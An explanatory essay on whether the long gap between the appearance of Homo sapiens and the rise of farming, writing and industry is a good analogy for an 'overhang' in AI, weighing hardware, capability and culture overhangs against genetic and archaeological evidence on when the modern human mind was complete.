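# The long lag before human technological takeoff as an analogy for AI overhang

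## What was the lag, and what is an overhang?

*Homo sapiens* appeared in Africa about 300,000 years ago, with a brain roughly like that of people today. For nearly all the time since then, people lived by hunting and gathering. Farming began within the last 12,000 years, and cities, writing and industry followed at a pace unlike anything earlier. The lag is the time between the appearance of that brain and this fast growth of technology.

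Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat the lag as a precedent when asking how abruptly AI might go from modest to transformative effects. Humans are the only known case of a general intelligence that changed its tools very slowly for a very long time and then remade the planet. The lesson for AI depends on what was happening during the lag. The human brain may already have been fully capable but unable to use that capacity until conditions allowed it, in which case it was what AI writers call an overhang. Or knowledge may have been accumulating all along, too slowly to leave much trace.

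### From the first fossils to industry

The oldest fossils that most palaeontologists assign to our species come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 300,000 years old. Researchers established that date only in 2017. Before then, the usual figure for the age of the species was about 200,000 years, which the British archaeologist Colin Renfrew used in a 2005 lecture. Renfrew (2006), in *Becoming Human*, identified a net of crossing lines on a piece of ochre, an iron-rich pigment, as the earliest decorative marking then known. The ochre comes from Blombos Cave in South Africa and was cut about 70,000 years ago. People at the same site also pierced seashells to make necklaces. Such behaviour probably developed gradually. *Mother Schema, Obstetric Dilemma, and the Origin of Behavioral Modernity* describes a gradual change between roughly 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, based on evidence including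 pigments, beads and grave goods.

The main spread out of Africa came 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, and people had reached Australia by about 45,000 years ago. Both happened in the Pleistocene, an epoch of repeated ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago. The Holocene, the warmer and steadier epoch that followed, still continues. Settled villages appeared in Western Asia around 11,000 years ago, and crops and herds came soon after. The first cities grew up in Mesopotamia not long after 4000 BC, and writing appeared shortly afterwards. Industry, meaning factories and steam power, dates from eighteenth-century Britain.

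That timeline covers one region, and Renfrew warned against applying it to all of them. People began farming millet in northern China, rice in southern China and maize in Central America, all without help from Western Asia. Cities appeared much later in Mesoamerica than in Mesopotamia. People in Australia continued to hunt and gather, and developed a rich culture without farms. Some advances did not last. People painted caves in France and Spain for thousands of years, and then the art disappeared.

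### The sapient paradox

Renfrew called the puzzle of the lag the sapient paradox, and his reasoning starts from genetics. Mitochondrial DNA passes only from mother to child and mutates slowly, at a rate geneticists assume is constant. By comparing this DNA in living people, they can draw a family tree and estimate when its branches split. The tree agrees reasonably well with the dated fossils, and it implies that everyone outside Africa descends from people who left 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. All populations today share the capacity for language, which Renfrew argued would be hard to explain unless the emigrants already had it. He concluded more broadly that a child born now differs very little in innate capacities from one born 60,000 years ago. On this view, genetic change cannot explain settled life, cities or writing.

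Renfrew therefore split human development into two phases. During the speciation phase, genetic and cultural evolution together produced the species, along with its tools, control of fire, speech and "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people feel and intend. During the tectonic phase (from the Greek for carpenter), the genes stayed much the same, while people changed their way of life by engaging with the material world in new ways. Renfrew (2013) stated the paradox in *Archaeological Evidence for Mind* by asking why the tectonic phase is only 10,000 years old if the genetic basis of humankind was there 200,000 years ago.

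The 2005 lecture starts the tectonic phase with the spread out of Africa, so the long wait for farming falls inside it. The 2013 text moves the start to farming, so the wait comes before it. The psychologist Merlin Donald, quoted in Bownds's *The sapient paradox* (2009), also starts the tectonic phase 10,000 years ago but places the speciation phase at least 70,000 to 100,000 years ago, which leaves a gap of "well over 50 000 years". The lag can therefore be put at 50,000 or 190,000 years, or at 290,000 if it is counted from the Moroccan fossils.

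The end point is just as open. The table counts the lag from three possible starting dates to four possible ends, in rounded years.

| End point | Years ago | Counted from the oldest fossils (300,000 years ago) | Counted from Renfrew's date for the species (200,000) | Counted from the spread out of Africa (60,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beads and engraved ochre at Blombos | 70,000 | 230,000 | 130,000 | no lag: the beads are older |
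| Farming in Western Asia | 11,000 | 290,000 | 190,000 | 50,000 |
| Writing in Mesopotamia | 5,500 | 295,000 | 195,000 | 55,000 |
| Industry in Britain | 250 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 60,000 |

Over such a long span, it hardly matters whether the lag ends with farming or with industry, but it matters a good deal whether beads are taken as the sign of a modern mind. If they are, and takeoff began with the spread out of Africa, there is no lag to explain. Counting from the oldest fossils instead still leaves a lag of 230,000 years.

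The possible explanations for the lag also depend on the end point chosen. A late date for beads would cast doubt on whether the early brain was complete, while a late date for farming could be explained by climate and population. Industry came thousands of years after writing, and nobody thinks human brains changed much in between, so biology is very unlikely to explain that delay. Renfrew proposed that the missing ingredient was shared ideas such as property and money, which took hold only once people had settled down.

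### What an overhang is

An overhang is a stock of one input to progress that has built up unused because another input is missing. People can use the stock quickly once the missing input arrives, and that arrival is the release condition.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a simple example, with speed as the stock and range as the missing input. Katja Grace (2020), of the research group AI Impacts, describes it in a survey of sudden jumps in technology. Until 1919 the fastest way across was by ship. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. But the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required flying some 1,600 miles non-stop. Over the next sixteen years aeroplanes gained speed faster than ships did, but none of that speed counted towards the ocean record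 until they could fly far enough. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

The jump occurred because aeroplanes needed a minimum range to cross the ocean. If the 1903 machine had had that range, it would have beaten the trend for ships by only about six years, and later aeroplanes would have improved the record gradually, so no unused speed would have built up. The jump in 1919 was in the time people needed to cross an ocean, not in aeroplane speed, which had been rising all along. Anyone looking for an overhang in prehistory also has to choose whether to measure what people could do or what they did.

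By 2008, people in AI were using the word "overhang" for computers. In *Hard takeoff*, an essay from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky noted that a processor runs at two billion cycles per second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times per second. Nobody knew how to make such machines think. Yudkowsky argued that hardware had run ahead of theory, so getting the theory right could produce "a huge, discontinuous jolt". He also described experimental data that people had gathered but used badly as an overhang.

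Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk given with Carl Shulman, set out the logic more fully. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have no spare machines to run copies, and further growth will have to wait for new hardware. If software is the bottleneck, computers will keep improving after they are powerful enough for human-level AI, so once the right program is found, its makers can immediately run many copies, or faster ones. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the software arrives twenty years after the hardware is good enough, the money that would once have run a single copy will run about a thousand. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that the later AI arrives, the more abrupt its arrival is likely to be.

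Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discussed the idea in 2012, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wide readership in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By then, "overhang" had the meaning given in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them appears.

Critics soon asked why such a useful stock would go unused. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that a promising AI would already be running on about as much hardware as its makers could plausibly get. A contributor to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, similarly argued that an AI able to profit from reading the internet at high speed would probably have read most of it while becoming that capable. The objection is strong wherever a half-finished system can make some use of the stock. An overhang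 needs a barrier, like the Atlantic, that makes partial progress useless for exploiting the stock. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities) makes the related point that copying software onto many machines can enlarge a jump that has some other cause, but it is hard to see how copying could create one.

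The vocabulary has since spread, and its meaning has become less clear. *Taboo “compute overhang”* warns that many people will misunderstand the phrase unless the speaker defines it. The post considers fixing one official meaning, the best candidate being that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, but concludes that people should probably avoid the term or define it every time. A hardware overhang is more computing power than present AI software can use well. It differs from a capability overhang, which is a gap between what AI models can do and what people draw out of them or do with them.

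### How to measure a takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to transformative effects. It is gradual if it follows earlier trends, and sudden if it far exceeds them in a short time. People who argue about takeoff often use more precise definitions, which differ from one another. Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses world output instead, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, while the world economy now grows around 3 percent. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be an upheaval, and Bostrom would have called it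 moderate if it ran its course within a few years.

Output can also be a misleading measure. AI may improve steadily but barely affect the economy until late, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. If an AI sector of 0.1 units grows tenfold every year alongside a static economy of 100 units, total output rises by about 1 percent in the first year, 9 percent in the second, 82 percent in the third and 450 percent in the fourth. The AI sector grows at a constant rate, but the economy skips the four-year doubling, so this takeoff is sudden by Christiano's test. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, avoids the problem by looking at ability instead of output. He asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

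For single technologies there is a more exact tool. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by the number of years of earlier progress that one advance delivers at once:

size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ (earlier progress per year) − years elapsed

If a quantity had been growing by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts call a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. In 38 historical trends, they found ten events that caused a large discontinuity and clearly broke with the earlier trend, including the 1919 flight and the first nuclear weapons. They had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the true rate for technology in general is probably lower.

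The measure is hard to apply to prehistory. It needs an earlier trend, and the number of written texts before writing was zero, which would make the first clay tablet an infinitely large jump. AI Impacts set such cases aside. The result also depends on the curve one fits to the past. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. If their growth was hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate kept rising towards a point where size would become infinite, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. World output over the last 10,000 years also fits a hyperbolic pattern, according to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, so any claim that farming or industry broke with the past depends on the choice of curve too.

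Some of the largest changes are lasting increases in the speed of growth (rate changes) rather than one-time jumps to a higher output (level changes). In the centuries before the printing press, for example, book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years; soon afterwards it doubled every 43. Forecasts of sudden takeoff can refer to either kind of change. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress in a few years, which could happen through many quick steps without any single leap.

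### Two readings of the lag

Early in the AI debate, Yudkowsky's *Hard takeoff* treated a burst of more sophisticated artefacts a few tens of thousands of years ago as a slight hint that a mind can cross some threshold and become far more powerful. The essay links that burst to the arrival of the Cro-Magnons, early modern people in Europe, and so leaves out the lag. AI Impacts replies to such arguments that humans may owe their success less to the individual brain than to groups and language. The human brain is several times older than the burst, so both positions need restating.

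On the overhang reading, the lag was a period of latent capacity, when people already had the mental ability to farm and write but did neither. A release condition, perhaps the steadier climate of the Holocene or a large enough population, then allowed them to develop both within a few thousand years. AI may have a similar latent capacity, in which case adding one missing input could set off a sudden takeoff.

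On the accumulation reading, farming and writing depended on cumulative culture, the knowledge that generations build up beyond what one person could invent alone, so no one had a ready-made ability to do either. This knowledge grew slowly because small groups invented little and lost some of it in passing it on. AI would advance in the same way, with each technology serving as the base for the next, so its takeoff would be gradual. Hanson pictured AI advancing this way in the 2008 debate that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts.

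## Which part of AI would correspond to the waiting human brain?

On the overhang reading, the human brain was ready long before people made much use of it. To apply that reading to AI, we have to say which part corresponds to the brain and which to culture. Developers use computers, a learning algorithm and data, much of it human-written text, to train a model, which is a large set of learned numbers that converts an input into an output. Users then give the model instructions (prompts), connect it to tools such as a web browser, and fit it into their work. Any of these ingredients can be ready before the others, so "the lag was an overhang" can become at least four different claims about AI.

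| What plays the part of the brain | Stock | Missing input | What release would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Computers able to run powerful AI | A better algorithm | Many copies of a powerful AI, or very fast ones, soon after someone finds the algorithm |
| A trained model, with culture as its equipment | Abilities the model already has | Prompts, tools and memory | The same model does much harder work with little or no new training |
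| A trained model, with culture as the society around it | Abilities that users could already draw on | Firms and institutions that know how to use them | Economic output rises although the models stay the same |
| A future AI, which arrives late | Recorded human knowledge | A learner able to absorb it all | Rapid progress up to about the limit of what people know |

### Computing power and algorithms

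If the brain corresponds to computing power, the claim is about a hardware overhang, meaning existing computing power that a better algorithm would put to use. According to LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, an AGI might then need only a small fraction of the easily available hardware.

A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* points out that this could happen at two different moments. Someone might find an algorithm good enough for AGI before developers have scaled training to the largest runs they could manage. Or the first AGI might use its computers inefficiently, and research done with its help might quickly find designs that get more intelligence out of the same machines. The first case concerns how suddenly AGI arrives, and the second how fast it improves afterwards.

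The analogy with prehistory is loose. A brain comes with its learning algorithm built in, and culture did not replace that algorithm. People also could not copy a skilled toolmaker the way they can copy a trained AI onto spare hardware. The closest human equivalent to running more copies is population growth, but each new person takes years to raise and teach.

### A model and its equipment

The brain could instead correspond to a trained model, and culture to the model's prompts, tools and memory. When OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that it had a "capability overhang", meaning that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything it could do. Clark expected people to discover its cleverer uses together over the following months and years.

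Of the four claims, this one looks most like the human story, in which the same brain achieved more in new surroundings. But memory complicates the comparison. Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that people keep updating what they know while they work on a problem, and that someone who could not do so would be like an amnesiac. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not learn this way, because its training ended before anyone asked it a question. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the GPT-5 press briefing that AGI would come when AIs can learn continuously.

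A developer can give a model a notebook or a database without altering the model. If that is enough for lasting learning, then memory is a kind of equipment, and adding it could let the model use abilities it already had. But if lasting learning needs a new training method, the old model lacked the ability.

### A model and its users

In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) used "capability overhang" differently, to mean the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them at scale. Clark was writing about abilities that nobody had found, whereas OpenAI's gap also includes abilities that experts know well and most firms ignore. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in a post covered by Fortune (2026) that the idea kept coming up at that month's World Economic Forum in Davos.

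OpenAI's own wording varies. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares what AI tools can do with how typical users use them. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments, introduced the same research in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), but he described the overhang as the gap between people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. These gaps can move in opposite directions. If OpenAI released a much better model and everyone used it equally badly, Osborne's gap would vanish while the gap between ability and use would grow. OpenAI measures the overhang by comparing heavy ChatGPT users with typical ones, which it concedes is an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the most the tools can do.

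OpenAI divides the missing input into access to the tools and "agency", meaning the ability and incentive to put them to serious use. Both can arrive gradually. In testimony for the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) noted that farmers in the Wheat Belt adopted tractors in the 1920s, but that tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt. Part of that delay came from the machine itself. Rinehart quotes the economist Daniel Gross, who found that makers first developed tractors for narrow uses and only later made them general enough to spread widely. So for some of those years, the tractor had no unused ability that Corn Belt farmers could have put to work.

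Early humans had the brains and also had to learn new ways of living themselves. With AI, the latent ability is in the model, but people and firms have to do the learning. Renfrew's suggestion that humans lacked shared ideas such as property and money comes closest to this version of the analogy, since those are institutions too.

### Human knowledge and a late learner

A culture overhang is the stock of recorded human knowledge that a capable enough learner could absorb at once. Here the knowledge exists before the learner, which is the reverse of the order in prehistory. A closer human precedent than the lag would be a child born into a literate society, who can learn in twenty years what earlier generations took millennia to work out.

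Liimatainen (2022), in *Is there a culture overhang?*, expected AI to catch up quickly with what people know and then to slow down. Lukas Gloor, who thinks AI might start to exploit this knowledge abruptly, distinguishes it from data in a reply. He imagines a world in the year 1500 where people had recorded and labelled everything they did for thousands of years. An AI developer there would have a vast amount of data but would lack the culture of the last five centuries. The amount of knowledge available to an AI therefore depends on how much a reader could learn from the records, not on how many words they contain.

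All four claims treat AI as something like a mind. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reject this assumption in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They compare large models with earlier inventions that helped people learn from one another. In their view, AI would correspond to writing rather than to the brain, and would be a possible release condition for human minds. The comparison suits a chatbot that passes on what people have written, but it is less convincing for systems that, according to OpenAI, build software and do mathematical research.

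### Outer algorithm, inner algorithm and effects

One framework for comparing AI with human evolution separates three levels. An outer algorithm searches for a better inner algorithm, the inner algorithm does the thinking or acting, and the effects are the results in the world. Byrnes illustrates the first two with an AI that learns to play Pac-Man. The inner algorithm chooses moves based on the screen, and the outer algorithm edits it so that it plays better. In the human case, natural selection is the outer algorithm, the brain's way of working is the inner one, and farms and cities are among the effects.

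Writers draw the line between outer and inner algorithms in different places. Byrnes counts gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors, as an outer algorithm, with the trained model inside it. In another version, human researchers are the outer algorithm because they search for good designs, and gradient descent is at the inner level. The placements below follow Byrnes.

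On the overhang reading of the lag, evolution had already made the relevant changes to the brain, which then stayed the same while its effects changed. Two of the four claims about AI follow this pattern, since a model with better tools or better users can have larger effects while the model and the algorithm that trained it stay fixed.

Hardware overhang and culture overhang do not match the human case. Computing power is the machinery on which both algorithms run, and a hardware overhang ends when researchers find a better algorithm, usually a new way of training. A culture overhang ends when training produces a more capable learner, which is a change at the inner level. In human terms, both would require a new kind of brain at the end of the lag, but on the overhang reading there was none. AI could still have either kind of overhang, but the evidence would have to come from something other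 than the human lag.

Byrnes also proposes a different comparison, which is a problem for the claim about tools. He compares the genome to the code that engineers write, learning during a person's life to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. On this view, a hunter-gatherer of 60,000 years ago had much the same code as people today but was trained on different material. That adult could not write, though a child from the same band could learn to if raised today. Early humans' latent capacity was thus largely a capacity to learn, whereas a model with a capability overhang can already do the task if prompted the right way. If Byrnes's comparison is right, the lag is better evidence about what richer training could do than about what better prompts could.

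### The argument and its premises

An analogical argument uses similarities that people accept to support the claim that a further similarity exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* notes that such arguments generally give their conclusions more or less support and do not prove them. The argument from the lag needs five premises:

1. Human mental capacity was complete early in the lag.
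2. People made little use of it because an outside condition was missing.
3. The arrival of that condition caused a fast release.
4. AI has a matching stock and a matching missing condition.
5. Humans and AI do not differ in any other way that matters to the release.

The conclusion is that AI will also undergo a fast release when its missing condition arrives.

The premise of **complete capacity** is false if the brain kept changing in ways that farming or writing required. *Limits to Learning* describes how genes and culture can change together. Cooking reduced the need for strong jaws and a long gut, and a growing body of knowledge favoured a longer childhood. But a smaller jaw isn't evidence of a change in the mind. To refute the premise, a critic would have to find relevant changes in the brain or in the ability to learn, and date them to well within the last 300,000 years.

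The delay might have come from within culture. Byrnes describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which early humans had no reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, and no reason to listen if nobody was sharing. This could explain a long wait without appealing to a change in climate.

The two sorts of delay can look the same on a graph. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a pause in the progress of optical cables, followed by rapid growth that returned to the old trend. Nothing outside the technology caused the pause. Most new generations of cable needed one significant design change, but one needed three at once, so it came later and brought a bigger improvement. If farming also needed several inventions together, the lag could have ended quickly without any change in outside conditions.

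In a fast release, the new condition must have caused the growth, and the growth must have been fast. The order of events alone establishes neither. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external interrupted a trend and rapid catch-up followed. The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as war drew industry to other work, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. A jet car took the record in 1963, and two years of very rapid progress followed, although the record did not quite return to its earlier trend.

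One imperfect case in several hundred graphs is weak support. But the search was meant to show what would happen after a temporary ban on AI research, and many of the reasons AI Impacts gives for the lack of catching up apply to bans. Governments seldom lift bans completely, and investors and skilled workers leave the field in the meantime, whereas an ice age has no such effects. The search also excluded delays that came from within a technology, such as aeroplanes' lack of range before 1919. The better examples of sudden release, in flight and optical cables, therefore followed internal obstacles, but the argument from the lag depends on an external one.

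**A matching stock in AI.** What would refute this premise depends on which stock the argument uses:

- *Computing power* is not a spare stock if researchers need all of it to find better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the related objection that discovering such algorithms might require fast-growing computing power.
- *Hidden abilities in models* are a poor stock if developers have already drawn most of them out. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that many remain, and several replies dispute that the gap is large or growing.
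- *Abilities that firms fail to use* may be less useful than they appear. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), suspects that OpenAI's talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that it lacks a clear fit between product and market. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* similarly objects that AI may not be ready for use everywhere, and calls the company's warning partly advertising.
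- *Recorded knowledge* offers little further release if existing models have already absorbed most of what it can teach.

With so many candidates, someone looking for an overhang can find one behind almost any jump in AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a misleading analogy can persist because it leads researchers to construct data that fit it. A forecaster can guard against this by naming the accumulated resource and the missing condition before the jump occurs.

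The analogy assumes that there is no other important difference between human evolution and AI development. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope disputes this premise. A sharp left turn is a predicted sudden, general gain in AI capability that the methods used to align the AI can't keep up with. Pope argues that the human version happened for reasons specific to evolution. Natural selection changes genes slowly, over generations, and genes do not record what a person learns in life. Once people could pass on much more of that learning through culture, their abilities grew far faster than selection could have improved them. AI developers already train models directly on the recorded results of human learning, so they may have no comparable bottleneck to remove.

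Some differences, such as the ease of copying a trained model, would let AI's latent abilities emerge faster than those of humans did. The analogy would then fail because its premise would be false, but a sudden takeoff would be more likely than the human lag suggests.

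## Was human capacity already complete, and what was missing?

The argument from the lag starts with the claims that human mental capacity was complete early in prehistory and that people made little use of it because some outside condition was missing. "Complete" could mean that the brain has not changed since, or only that it was already good enough for farming and writing. The overhang reading needs only the second, weaker sense. If someone born 60,000 years ago could have learned to farm, then brains do not explain the delay, even if they changed in small ways later.

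### How early the capacity appeared

Human brains had reached their modern size by the time of the oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils. *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz, 2018) used CT scans to make virtual casts of the inside of 20 fossil skulls, and found that brain size 300,000 years ago already fell within today's range. The skulls from Jebel Irhoud held about 1,400 millilitres, according to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018).

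Brain size is a poor guide to what a brain can do, so the better evidence comes from living people. Renfrew reasoned that the people who left Africa must already have had the capacity for language, since all populations share it today. By the same reasoning, if two populations that separated even earlier share an ability, that implies the ability is older still. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* (Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2025) reports DNA sequences from 28 people who lived in southern Africa between 10,200 and 150 years ago. From the best-preserved genomes, it estimates that this population separated from the rest of humanity 240,000 to 310,000 years ago. Its descendants include today's Khoe-San peoples, whose children can learn to read and write like any others.

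In *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago*, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) used the first split between human populations to set a minimum age for the capacity for language. They collected 15 genetic studies of when the Khoe-San lineage separated from the others. The estimates ranged from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago, with a median of about 135,000. They dismissed an earlier estimate of 300,000 years as implausible, but nine months later Jakobsson and colleagues arrived at nearly that figure. Even the 135,000-year date puts the capacity for language more than 120,000 years before the first farms.

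This inference is not conclusive, because a useful mutation that arose after the split could have spread between populations that occasionally met. Jakobsson and colleagues found no sign of genes flowing into southernmost Africa from elsewhere until about 1,400 years ago, though some flowed out, perhaps as early as 70,000 years ago. So a late mutation that arose further north would have had difficulty reaching the south, but one that arose in the south could have spread outwards.

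The same genomes weaken the case for one proposed late improvement. Geneticists had linked a variant of the gene *TKTL1* to the growth of extra neurons in the frontal lobe, and had reported that nearly all living people have this variant, while Neanderthals had an older one. But the older version has a frequency of 32 percent among Khoe-San people today and had a frequency of 27 percent among the ancient southern Africans. Jakobsson and colleagues concluded that the newer version is unlikely to have mattered much for the modern mind. Among the protein changes that everyone in their sample shared and Neanderthals lacked, the clearest pattern was in genes for kidney function. They caution that the important changes may lie in DNA that controls when genes switch on, which is harder to interpret.

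### Whether the brain kept changing

The human brain kept changing shape long after it had stopped getting larger. People today have round braincases, whereas the skulls from Jebel Irhoud are long and low. Neubauer and colleagues found that the inside of the skull gradually became rounder and reached its present range of shapes between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Bulging increased in the parietal region, which contributes to attention, planning and tool use, and in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement and contributes to memory and language.

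In people today, the round shape forms within a few months around birth, when much of the brain's wiring develops. Neubauer and colleagues therefore suspect that genes affecting early brain development changed within our species. They also note that the shape changed as modern behaviour spread in the archaeological record. If they are right, the full modern brain could be as little as 35,000 years old and would still have been evolving for most of the lag.

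*Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens* (Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues, 2022) argues that the braincase changed shape because the face changed. The brain nearly stops growing at about five or six, but the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood, and a large face can alter the shape of the braincase behind it. So if early brains were different, the difference should already show in young children. The team digitally restored the skull of a child of six or seven who died at Herto in Ethiopia about 160,000 years ago, and compared it with two other fossil children and with children today. The fossil children's braincases did not differ significantly from modern ones, although those of fossil adults did. The team concluded that the brain has not evolved substantially for about 200,000 years, and that changes in diet and way of life probably explain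 the smaller face.

This is a good test of the earlier claim, since a change in wiring around birth should be visible by age six. But three children are a very small sample, and they fall at the edge of the modern range, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed. A cast of the skull's interior also preserves only the brain's outline, and brains with the same outline could be wired differently. The fossils provide no firm evidence of a late mental upgrade, but they don't rule one out.

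Herding, like cooking, altered human genes. After people took it up, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread among them. Sterelny (2023), in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise*, stresses that in such cases the new way of life comes first and quickly, and the genetic change follows. Sahul, the ice-age landmass that joined Australia to New Guinea, had plants, animals and climates unlike those its first settlers had left. They still occupied most or all of it within a few thousand years of arriving, mainly by learning.

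The largest study of recent genetic change is *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (*Nature*, April 2026). Akbari, Perry and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years, along with 6,438 living people. To detect directional selection, they tested whether each genetic variant's frequency had kept moving in one direction more than migration and chance would explain. They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of such selection was above 99 percent.

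For each trait, Akbari and colleagues also combined the genetic variants that predict it today into a single score and followed that score through time. The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, and the score for schizophrenia fell by the same amount. Most of the rise in the intelligence score came before about 2,000 years ago. These results are the most direct challenge yet to Renfrew's belief that innate capacities have barely changed in 60,000 years.

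This challenge is weaker than it looks from the numbers alone. The scores come from studies of people in industrial societies, and nobody knows what effects the same variants had in Bronze Age farmers. Variants that raise the intelligence score overlap heavily with those that lower risk factors for type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. When Akbari and colleagues split the genetic score for years of schooling into a cognitive and a non-cognitive part, they could not tell which part selection had favoured, and they found no trend in the score for brain volume. Their evidence also covers only one region of the world.

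Timing is another problem with using the result against the overhang reading. People in Western Asia began farming near the start of the ten thousand years in question, so most of the genetic change came after farming and cannot have caused it. People in China and Central America also began farming without taking part in this stretch of West Eurasian evolution. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested for selection in 7,244 people from five regions of the world and found 31 clear signals, many of them shared between regions. They suggest that farming may have put similar pressures on people everywhere, which would make farming a cause of genetic change.

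Akbari and colleagues point out that if selection this widespread had acted steadily for tens of thousands of years, populations today would be completely different at many places in the genome, but they differ that much at only a handful. Either selection kept changing direction, or it became much stronger in the Holocene as people's lives changed. Both explanations make it less likely that a long, steady improvement in the brain finally made farming possible.

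So human capacity was doubtfully complete in the strong sense, since human genes plainly kept changing. Completeness in the weaker sense is well supported. People were almost certainly able to learn farming by the time they spread out of Africa, and probably by the first population split, whichever date for that split is right.

### Whether there was a lag at all

Some archaeologists doubt that early people behaved very differently from later ones. In the 1980s and 1990s, many researchers believed in a "human revolution" 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, when art, fine tools and perhaps language arrived together. Modern-looking skeletons from Africa were much older, which implied a lag between modern bodies and modern behaviour. In *The revolution that wasn't*, McBrearty and Brooks (2000) argued that the lag seemed to exist because archaeologists had taken the European record as their standard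 and underrated the African Middle Stone Age, which lasted from about 300,000 to 30,000 years ago. Blades, bone tools, fishing, pigments and long-distance trade all appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution.

These finds come from sites far apart in place and time, so McBrearty and Brooks concluded that people assembled modern behaviour gradually in Africa and later took it to other continents. They also suggested counting the makers of the first Middle Stone Age tools as members of our species. On that view, the species and the first signs of its characteristic behaviour both appeared 250,000 to 300,000 years ago, with no gap between them.

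Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, agree that there was no revolution, but they do not see a steady build-up either. Innovations appeared in one part of Africa, lasted for a while and disappeared, and there were long periods when little changed. From about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago, for example, people at Varsche River in southern Africa made flasks from ostrich eggs and heated stone to make it easier to work. After that, their tools became much like those of their neighbours. Scerri and Will infer that people across Africa had similar mental capacities and expressed them differently, depending largely on how many people there were and how well their groups were connected. They think the population took many millennia to reach the critical mass at which knowledge could build up without being lost again.

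*Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (American Scientist, 2011) argues for dropping the idea of behavioural modernity altogether. It sorts stone tools from East African sites between 284,000 and 6,000 years old by five basic techniques. The mix of techniques varied widely throughout the period, whereas if behaviour had been improving, later sites should have added new techniques to the old ones. The method is crude, as the article admits, because it records only whether a technique is present. It would miss better workmanship, and it can't detect anything made of wood, hide or string.

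These archaeologists have nearly eliminated the lag if it is measured up to the first beads and pigments, but the lag before farming remains, because no one has found a farm from the Pleistocene. They also found skills that appeared, lasted for some thousands of years and vanished, which gives the overhang reading some support. We would expect this pattern if people had the ability all along and something kept them from holding on to their gains.

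### Population

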